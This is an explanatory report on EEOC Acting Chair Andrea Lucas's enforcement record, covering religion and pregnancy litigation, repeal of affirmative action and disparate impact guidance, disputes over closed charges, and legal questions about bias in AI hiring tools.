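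The agency plans to revise the rule but continues to sue under the Act. Most of the latest cases involve employers who penalized workers for pregnancy-related absences or resisted their requests to temporarily avoid strenuous work, according to Law360's *Time Off, Light Duty Denials Drive EEOC Pregnancy Litigation*. These cases involve the law's core protections, on which Lucas and the rule's supporters agree. The revision matters more for workers whose conditions are less directly related to pregnancy, such as those seeking fertility treatment.

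### Religion

Lucas's interest in religious discrimination also predates her time as Acting Chair. She spoke about antisemitism at work in a January 2022 webinar with Sonderling, and in December 2023 she joined a panel called "It's Not Just Colleges: Corporate DEI and Anti-Semitism". The Supreme Court had helped her cause in June 2023, when its decision in *Groff v. DeJoy* made it harder for employers to refuse religious accommodations.

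The largest result so far is a $21 million settlement with Columbia University over antisemitism. According to Smith, Gambrell & Russell's *The EEOC's FY 2025 Performance Report*, the settlement shows that the agency is willing to use charges filed by commissioners to advance its priorities. The agency also recovered millions of dollars for workers whose employers had refused them religious exemptions from Covid-19 vaccine mandates. It sued Apple for allegedly failing to accommodate a Jewish employee who asked not to work on the weekend, a claim Apple strongly denied.

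New religious discrimination lawsuits rose from four in fiscal 2024 to 11 in fiscal 2025, then rose about another 50% in fiscal 2026, according to Law360's *EEOC Making Good On Promise To Combat Religious Bias*. Lucas's choices are probably not the only reason, since religious charges had surged after the pandemic and left a backlog of possible cases.

This priority has attracted less criticism than the others. The National Women's Law Center and its allies did not object to it in their long letter opposing her second term, but they did point out that some religious workers benefit from disparate impact claims, which Lucas has stopped pursuing. For example, a strict attendance policy can penalize people whose religious observances require schedule changes.

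### How the majority turned priorities into policy

In 2025, the Center argued that Lucas could not redirect the agency on her own, because the commissioners had voted for a different enforcement plan. The new majority replaced that plan with the National Enforcement Plan. Lucas signed it on June 4, 2026, and it took effect immediately. It guides the agency's investigations, lawsuits, public education and advice to employers until 2029, according to Cooley's *EEOC Issues New National Enforcement Plan* (2026).

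The plan repeats the first four items on her January 2025 list as "Chair priorities" and gives more detail. Its targets include race- or sex-based quotas, rules that require a diverse slate of candidates, diversity statements, and pay tied to demographic goals, according to DCI Consulting's *EEOC Revises National Enforcement Plan*. CalChamber also lists hiring programs with "aspirational goals". Jackson Lewis noted that the plan also covers vulnerable workers, systemic harassment and pregnancy accommodation.

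The commissioners divided by party over the plan. Lucas described it as a commitment to "merit-based, evenhanded enforcement", according to a law firm's article on Mondaq. Kotagal voted against it and said that it "furthers the weaponization of the agency" by spending limited resources on the administration's preferred causes. *Ex-Officials Call EEOC's New Enforcement Plan Simplistic* (Hoff, 2026) reports that a group of former senior EEOC and Labor Department officials also condemned it.

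On June 29, the Commission voted to rescind its 1979 affirmative action guidelines. They had given employers three steps to follow: analyze the workforce, establish a reasonable basis for acting, and then take reasonable action. Lucas maintained that the guidelines conflicted with Title VII and with more recent Supreme Court decisions. In a statement quoted by HR Dive (2026), she said that the repeal "reaffirms that Title VII's protections apply equally to all American workers".

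Kotagal replied that the guidelines applied only in narrow circumstances, where employers needed to overcome the effects of past or present barriers. She saw no evidence that anyone had abused them, according to HR Brew's *EEOC rescinds long-standing affirmative action guidance*. Her point about abuse doesn't fully answer Lucas, who objected to the guidelines even when employers followed them correctly, but it casts doubt on how urgent the repeal was. Randi Hyatt, a lawyer for employers, advised companies to keep their lawful equal opportunity efforts and make sure they didn't use protected traits as selection criteria.

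Third, the EEOC moved in 2026 to end EEO-1 reporting, in which larger employers give the agency the race, sex and job category of their workers each year. According to *Does your employer discriminate?* (Becker, 2026), investigators and attorneys have used the data to identify systemic discrimination, including in cases that led to some of the agency's largest settlements.

The proposal fits Lucas's view that group outcomes are not the measure of justice, but the data are useful even to someone who cares only about intentional discrimination. If a company employs almost no women in a job that many women in the area do, an investigator has a reason to ask how it hires. Without the reports, the agency would depend more on individual workers to notice a pattern and complain.

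### The lawsuits the agency has filed

The agency's lawsuits are less unusual than its announcements. Littler (2026) counted about 97 merits lawsuits (suits over discrimination itself) in the fiscal year that ended on September 30, 2026. That was similar to the previous year's 93 or 94, which was among the lowest totals in a decade. The EEOC also went to court at least a dozen times to enforce subpoenas. The cases focused on accommodations for disability, pregnancy and religion, according to Law360's *4 Takeaways As EEOC Wraps Up 2026 Fiscal Year*.

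In fiscal 2025, sex or pregnancy discrimination was an issue in 42 suits, disability in 35 and retaliation in 31, according to HRMorning's *New EEOC Report*. The defendants in pregnancy cases included Delta Air Lines and the meat processor Smithfield.

Lucas's defenders can fairly cite this record against the claim that she helps only white men. The agency keeps bringing disability cases, even though disability is not among her four headline priorities. She also has a role in those cases, because the commissioners have had to approve nearly every lawsuit since January 2026.

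Lawsuits are an incomplete measure of the EEOC's enforcement. An investigation can take years to reach court, so cases about DEI may still be coming. The agency also gets much of what it wants without suing. In fiscal 2025 it recovered a record $528 million before litigation, although its total recoveries of $660 million were slightly below the previous year's. Gerald Maatman, a defense lawyer, told HR Dive that the EEOC was securing more of its settlements before filing suit, sometimes by threatening to sue.

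### The dispute over closed charges

Most workers who go to the EEOC never end up in a lawsuit, so how the agency handles ordinary charges affects far more people than its litigation does. In *The EEOC Is Failing Workers While Hunting for Discrimination Claims*, Covert (2026) reported for *The Nation* that investigators were rapidly closing charges to make time for Lucas's priorities. Sebrina, a caregiver in Pennsylvania, said that a colleague had called her "colored" and that her employer suspended and later fired her after she complained. An investigator took up her case on August 14, 2026, and five days later the agency sent her a right-to-sue letter without investigating.

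Covert relied on three unnamed people inside the EEOC and three employment lawyers who regularly bring claims to it. The staff said Lucas had pressed them to handle many more inquiries without letting the backlog grow, while spending disproportionate effort on her priorities. Their account is plausible and matches an earlier one in Black Enterprise. There, more than a dozen current and former employees, Republicans and Democrats, described staff moving claims of bias against white men ahead of others. But readers can't check unnamed sources, and lawyers who represent workers have an interest in more thorough investigations.

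In response to the staff's earlier complaints, EEOC spokesman Connor Clegg said that the agency had recovered nearly $660 million for about 18,000 victims of discrimination in fiscal 2025. The agency also greatly reduced its backlog that year, according to *EEOC Says 2025 Bias Recoveries Hit $660M, Backlog Falls* (Gurrieri, 2026). The smaller backlog is consistent with both the staff's account and the agency's, because an agency can reduce its backlog by working efficiently or by closing charges without investigating them.

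Other evidence suggests that Lucas is at most part of the explanation. *Uptick in Early EEOC Charge Dismissals May Indicate Change Within Agency* (2026), an alert from the law firm Parker Poe, described a marked increase in early closures over "the past several years", a period that began before she took charge. The firm called its evidence "somewhat anecdotal" and noted that some workers' lawyers request early closure so that they can go to court. The EEOC's workload has also grown, with 91,503 new charges in fiscal 2025, up 3.4%. Annual figures on how many charges the agency closes before the employer responds would do more to settle the question than further interviews.

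In a related dispute about federal employees, a union and two female prison guards sued the EEOC in 2026 for suspending their class complaint of sexual harassment. They cited a December 10, 2025, order in which an EEOC administrative judge wrote that the pause applied to "all class cases in the federal sector". The EEOC's chief operating officer told the court that the judge had issued it in error and that it was an "isolated incident", according to Olson (2026), in *US civil rights agency denies issuing order*. The agency gave the case to another judge, who scheduled further proceedings.

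Joseph Sellers, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, did not believe the explanation. He and his colleagues said that at least five other class complaints had stalled for months, including cases against the FBI and the Defense Department. After the lawsuit began, judges issued scheduling orders in the guards' case and two of the others on the same day. That timing makes it hard to accept that one judge's mistake was the whole explanation, but it doesn't show who ordered the delays or whether Lucas knew of them.

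## Her record on artificial intelligence in hiring

Lucas made her main public statement on AI in hiring at an EEOC hearing on automated employment tools, held on January 31, 2023. She was then one of two Republicans on an evenly divided Commission. According to a machine-made transcript, the EEOC's *Navigating Employment Discrimination in AI and Automated Systems* (2023), she said that greater reliance on AI could lead to both intentional and unintentional discrimination, and that even its proponents recognized this. She wanted the agency to help employers prevent discrimination without over-regulating them. In her view, existing laws such as Title VII already gave workers strong protection if the agency used them fully and reexamined provisions it had neglected.

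Sonderling, the other Republican, pointed out that none of the hearing's 12 witnesses had ever designed, sold or bought an AI hiring tool, and Lucas agreed that this was a serious gap. She thought that if vendors caused many of the problems, as some critics argue, the agency had to deal with them directly.

### Vendors and demographic data

Lucas asked whether AI vendors could themselves be liable under Title VII. The statute has separate rules for employment agencies, which it defines as those that regularly find workers for employers or jobs for workers. Pauline Kim, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, told her that job-matching platforms fit that definition fairly comfortably. Kim was less sure about sites such as Facebook that carry job ads among many others. She thought some vendors of hiring software would qualify, depending on what they built and how employers used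 it.

Lucas then suggested a second route, a legal theory under which a company can be liable for interfering with someone's chances of working for another employer. Kim thought the theory was better suited to intentional discrimination, although it might cover a company that kept using a tool after learning the tool was biased.

These were fairly bold questions for a former management lawyer who had just warned against over-regulation. One vendor's software can screen applicants for many employers, so a case against the vendor could have a wider effect than a case against any one of its customers. Her questions also make clearer what she meant by neglected provisions, since the rules for employment agencies are as old as Title VII and can be enforced without new legislation.

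She was more cautious about using demographic data to correct an algorithm. Kim had argued that developers need to know applicants' race and sex to find out whether a tool is biased. Lucas compared this with a mass layoff, in which managers choose whom to dismiss and someone else then checks the list for disparities. That process separates the decision-maker from the auditor. She worried that if developers built demographic data into the algorithm, the same system would do both jobs, and nobody could make it disregard the information it had about each applicant.

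Kim replied that many uses of the data were lawful, such as checking whether a tool made more errors about one group. She conceded that the law was unclear when the data influenced the predictions themselves.

Lucas also said that some of her former clients had hesitated to test for disparate impact because they would have to deal with any problem they found. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, had described the same reluctance among companies that develop AI. Any rule that makes testing risky will therefore tend to discourage it.

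Later in the hearing, Lucas said the laws against age discrimination were under-enforced. She feared that an employer using AI to protect racial or gender diversity in a layoff might push out older workers. She noted that employers who ask older workers to waive their claims in a group layoff must already disclose how they chose whom to lay off, and that this requirement would cover choices made with AI.

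Lucas does not appear to have made a comparable statement about AI in hiring since then. The rest of her record is the agency's actions under her leadership, most of which concern disparate impact in general.

### The earlier guidance and the four-fifths rule

The EEOC started an AI initiative in 2021 and had published guidance on AI and the Americans with Disabilities Act by the time of the hearing, according to Sidley's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission Looks at AI* (2023). The guidance warned employers that software could screen out people with disabilities who were able to do the job, and that applicants might need an accommodation, such as a different test format. In May 2023, the agency added a document on Title VII, which explained that ordinary disparate impact rules apply to hiring software and that an employer can be liable for a tool that a vendor designed.

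The 2023 document relied on the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal agencies adopted in 1978. The guidelines include the four-fifths rule, a quick check for disparate impact. An employer calculates the rate at which each group passes a screen, then divides the lower rate by the higher one. A result below 0.8 suggests that the screen may have a disparate impact.

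Suppose a screening tool passes 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. The women's pass rate is 0.6 times the men's, well below 0.8. To reach 0.8, the tool would have to pass 40 women.

The rule is only a rule of thumb, because it ignores the number of applicants. If the tool had passed five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio would again be 0.6, but the gap could easily be due to chance. With 100 men and 100 women, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a hundred times. If a very large employer passed 50% of 10,000 men and 42% of 10,000 women, the ratio would be 0.84, which satisfies the rule even though the gap is almost certainly not due to chance. Burrows complained at the hearing that employers and vendors treated the rule as the whole test.

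Such a gap can arise without anyone intending it. Kim explained that if a company trains software on its past hiring decisions and those decisions favored men, the software may learn the same preference. Removing sex from the data may not help, because other details can correlate with it. A tool might give lower scores to applicants with a break in employment, which would affect more women if more women than men had taken time off to raise children.

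A woman rejected by that tool would struggle to prove disparate treatment, since no one set out to exclude women. Under disparate impact, she could start by showing the gap between men's and women's results, and the employer would then have to prove business necessity. Even if it did, she could win by showing that it had refused a suitable alternative.

Manish Raghavan, an MIT computer scientist who testified at the hearing, said such alternatives are often available. He described one model with 90% accuracy and a large gap between groups, and another with 89.5% accuracy and a much smaller gap. Developers who look only for accuracy will pick the first model without noticing the second.

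If the employer in the example lowered the passing score for women until ten more passed, a man with the same score as those ten women would be rejected because of his sex, which is disparate treatment. In 1991, Congress also specifically prohibited employers from adjusting test scores or using different cutoffs by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The safer fix is to change the tool for everyone, for instance by dropping the employment-break factor if it doesn't predict performance. Lucas's question about auditors and decision-makers concerned the cases in between, where a developer uses data about sex to build a model that then scores men and women by the same formula.

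### The retreat from disparate impact

The EEOC removed its AI documents from its website on January 27, 2025, a week after Lucas became Acting Chair. On January 23, Trump had signed an executive order replacing President Biden's AI policy. Removing the documents did not change the law, and Lucas did not need a majority to do it because the Commission had never voted on them.

The larger change came from an executive order on disparate impact that Trump signed in April 2025. In it, he objected that the doctrine created a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever groups had different outcomes, as quoted in a later Justice Department press release. He called for eliminating the use of disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree" possible, as Scott noted in his January 2026 letter to Lucas. Lucas had already pledged to keep her priorities in line with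 the President's orders.

That September, an internal memo directed staff to close charges based only on disparate impact. Rep. Bobby Scott condemned the decision on September 22, according to his office. A worker who also alleged intentional discrimination could keep that part of the charge open, but this is little help to someone rejected by software whose designers did not intend to discriminate.

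On February 2, 2026, Lucas wrote to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, to ask whether Title VII's disparate impact provisions were constitutional as the EEOC and others interpreted them. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), issued on June 9, the office concluded that they were not.

Lucas, whose letter had set the process in motion, welcomed the opinion. In a statement that the Justice Department published, she called it "thoughtful and insightful" and said it would clarify the constitutional limits of disparate impact. The opinion also declared the EEOC's affirmative action guidelines unlawful, and the Commission rescinded them 20 days later.

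The EEOC next rescinded its 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records. Colvin's *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (2026) explained that the document outlined best practices for screening applicants with a criminal history. The guidance discouraged blanket bans and advised employers to consider the offense, how long ago it happened and the job in question. The White House received the repeal for review on October 6, according to Littler's *EEOC Preparing to Repeal Guidance on Use of Arrest and Criminal Records* (2026), and the Commission approved it on October 28.

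The repeal took effect immediately. The EEOC said employers could keep any lawful practices they had adopted because of the guidance. Lucas said the vote reaffirmed the agency's commitment to enforcing Title VII within the Constitution and "the limits Congress placed on the EEOC's authority".

The EEOC may rescind the Uniform Guidelines next. The proposal to do so also went to the White House in October 2026, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The government's regulatory agenda projected a final rule in November, effective in January 2027, the National Law Review reported, but the EEOC does not appear to have issued the rule by early December. The repeal would not bind the other agencies that use the guidelines. One of them, the federal government's personnel office (OPM), said it had already removed the guidelines from its regulations in July, citing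 the Justice Department's opinion.

Several witnesses at the 2023 hearing had also wanted to change the guidelines, but for different reasons. Matthew Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, said the guidelines had not kept up with decades of changes in law and social science. Raghavan noted that they don't explicitly tell employers to check whether a tool predicts performance equally well for each group, so many companies never check. These witnesses wanted employers to test more, and repealing the guidelines would remove the existing standard without addressing that concern.

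### The arguments over disparate impact

The Office of Legal Counsel objects mainly that disparate impact pushes employers to discriminate. Almost every job requirement affects some group more than another, so a cautious employer watches its numbers for each group and adjusts its decisions to keep them balanced. The government may not discriminate by race, and the office argues that it may not pressure companies to do so either.

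Its best example is *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court case. The fire department in New Haven, Connecticut, gave a promotion exam on which white firefighters did better than others, and the city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact lawsuit. Firefighters who had done well lost their chance of promotion because of other people's race.

But those firefighters won. The Court held that the city had violated Title VII's ban on disparate treatment because it lacked strong evidence that it would have lost the lawsuit it feared. A defender of disparate impact can say the law already punishes employers who overreact. The opinion argues in reply that the city gave in to the pressure even though it faced no real liability, and that other employers may do the same without being sued. This argument has some force, but it supports clearer rules on when an employer is safe at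 least as well as it supports weaker protection for applicants.

The case for the disparate impact doctrine goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test, which disproportionately excluded Black workers and had no significant relationship to job performance. Although lower courts had found no intentional discrimination, the Supreme Court ruled against the company because Congress had been concerned with the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives behind them. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. Scott calls the doctrine "one of the most effective tools" against entrenched bias.

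Because the doctrine is in the statute, the Office of Legal Counsel did not try to abolish it. It reinterpreted the test instead, in three ways:

- An employer need only show that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose.
- A worker must prove that the specific practice caused the gap.
- A worker must also produce evidence of an available alternative that is equally effective and causes less disparity.

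The first change is the hardest to reconcile with the statute, which uses the word "necessity". Something can be convenient for a business without being necessary to it, although the opinion's defenders can point out that Congress never defined the term.

All three changes would make the woman's case against the screening tool much harder. The employer could probably offer some plausible reason for using the tool. She would have to separate its effect from that of the other steps in hiring, and Adam Klein, a plaintiffs' lawyer, had told the Commission in 2023 that this was very difficult with AI. If she proposed Raghavan's second model as the alternative, the employer could argue that, at 89.5% accuracy, it is not equally effective.

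### What remains in force

The opinion did not amend Title VII or end disparate impact claims by private plaintiffs or under state law, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) explains. It is not a court ruling and binds only the EEOC, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Judges can reject its reasoning. An employer that stops checking its software because the EEOC has lost interest could still face a lawsuit from applicants. Some local rules go further than federal law. New York City, for example, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias and publish a summary of the results.

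Private lawsuits are a weak substitute for agency enforcement in cases about AI, however, because applicants rarely know that software rejected them. Klein told the Commission that people do not come to his firm saying that an algorithm discriminated against them. He urged the commissioners to use their power to open investigations without waiting for a complaint. Lucas can still use that power against an employer or vendor that deliberately builds a racial or gender preference into a hiring tool. The agency now largely leaves it to applicants to find out when a tool excludes people by accident.
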